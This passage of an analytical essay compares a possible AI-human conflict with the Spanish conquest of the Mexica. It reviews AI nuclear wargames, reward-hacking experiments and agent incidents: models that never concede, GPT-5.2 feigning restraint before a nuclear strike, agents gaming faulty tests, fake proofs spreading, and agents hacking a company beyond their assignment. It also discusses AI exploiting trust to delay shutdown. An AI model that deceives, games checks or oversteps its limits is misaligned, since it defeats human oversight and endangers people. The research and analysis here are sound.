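Payne then tested how models behave when they command rival nuclear powers. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

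No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose effects Payne could observe.

The models differed more in how far they would go. The table gives the share of games in which each reached a given level.

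| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

The last column exaggerates GPT-5.2's willingness to start a full nuclear war. The simulation included random accidents that made some actions more severe than the player intended, and these accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's cases. Gemini's one case was deliberate. Claude never started a full nuclear war, but once a game turned nuclear it usually did more than it had announced, which would make it hard to bargain with.

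GPT-5.2's conduct is most relevant to the third premise. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. In one game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the next turn, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive. The Mexica made a similar mistake when they trusted the Spaniards at Toxcatl after living alongside them for about six months.

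GPT-5.2 described that attack as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", justifying an extreme act in the language of people who accept limits in war. Human leaders have done the same. The episode is a good reason not to rely on a model's description of its own restraint, but it does not suggest a mind without human norms.

Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming. He suggests that training may have made it easier for models to learn to escalate than to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations. The scenarios may also have discouraged concessions. In some, a leader who backed down risked losing allies, and in others defeat at the deadline was final. One leader's profile called for risk-taking and unpredictability. Every game ended with a winner. A model that played its role well in these games might never concede, even if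 it would behave differently when real people could die.

The deadline effect is also uncertain, because the games with deadlines had different stories from those without, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. No people played the same games for comparison, and all three models are much less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

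Earlier studies offer some support. Payne describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but their behavior also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. It is therefore risky to infer from any one result how a model would generally behave in war.

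None of these exercises tests the parallel's main claim, that an AI would fight people without restraint for goals of its own. The models were playing human leaders, and they reasoned about credibility and resolve much as Cold War strategists did. If they behaved ruthlessly, they may have learned to do so from people, but such behavior is still a good reason to keep them away from nuclear decisions.

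### Keeping rules on ordinary tasks

Experiments on cheating test whether agents obey a rule when breaking it would help them. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test. They could instead submit honest code that failed, or report the fault. Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

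Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' work. A third of them cheated in the first round, when the record was empty, so they could not have been copying one another. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests was accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. They evidently paid more attention to what would be accepted than to what the rules forbade.

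Cheating spread quickly once agents could see it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A norm that seems firm in one agent can therefore fail in a group. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly concludes from real incidents that safe behaviour by individual agents often did not carry over to groups.

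Some agents also defend the rules. Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, according to tbreak, a technology site. After one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers, refused to continue and filed complaints, although no human had alerted them. All the agents, cheats and whistleblowers alike, were copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The whistleblowing counts against any simple claim that AI systems lack norms, but it did not stop the fakes from spreading.

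Agents have broken more serious rules outside such experiments. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that most of the agents kept going even though they often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment.

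These results are weak evidence of how an AI would behave in war. An agent that cheats to pass a test may have no goal of hurting anyone, and it may treat a rule about code very differently from a rule about killing. It also has no enemy who might surrender or retaliate, so we cannot infer from its conduct whether it would accept a surrender. The results are better evidence that developers cannot assume an agent will keep a rule just because they have stated it, especially if the agent works in a group or expects breaking the rule to succeed.

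### Whether people would adapt in time

The third premise, that people would expect restraint anyway, looks doubtful at first. Moctezuma could find almost nobody who knew anything about the Spaniards, whereas people have imagined hostile machines for more than a century and can read in books such as Yudkowsky and Soares's that they should expect no mercy. Researchers can also run the same model thousands of times and examine what it does. *Some random thoughts* recommends this kind of study to any weaker party, and counts learning the opponent's norms, language and factions among the most reliable things such a party can do.

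But even well-informed people could become too trusting. An AI that had been helpful for years would give them reason to expect more of the same, as GPT-5.2's restraint did for its opponents in Payne's games. It could behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, or because it still needed people. Anthropic admits that, despite progress in alignment, "we know very little" about how agents behave when they interact, so people could easily put too much trust in a long record of good behaviour.

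The fourth premise depends on speed. The Mexica had almost a year to adapt before the siege, but a conflict with an AI might leave much less time. The fake proofs in the DeepMind study spread faster than most committees could hold a meeting, and Anthropic warns that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed will be enough. People could use other AI systems to respond faster, much as the Māori adopted British guns, but this would help only if those systems were reliable and did not help the attacker.

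If an AI were strong enough to win within hours, however, its lack of restraint would explain little about why it won. Even people who expected no mercy would lose. Its lack of restraint would mainly affect how many of them survived. A weak AI that broke every rule would mostly alert people to the danger, and they could shut it down.

A difference in norms could decide the outcome only between these extremes, where the AI is strong enough to exploit people's trust but not to win without it. People might delay shutting it down because they thought they were negotiating with it, or keep obeying a leader it controlled. The seizure of Moctezuma is a much closer precedent than the taking of captives in battle. A few hundred Spaniards gained a hold over Tenochtitlan because its ruler had let them in as guests. They kept it for about six months, until their violence turned the city against them.
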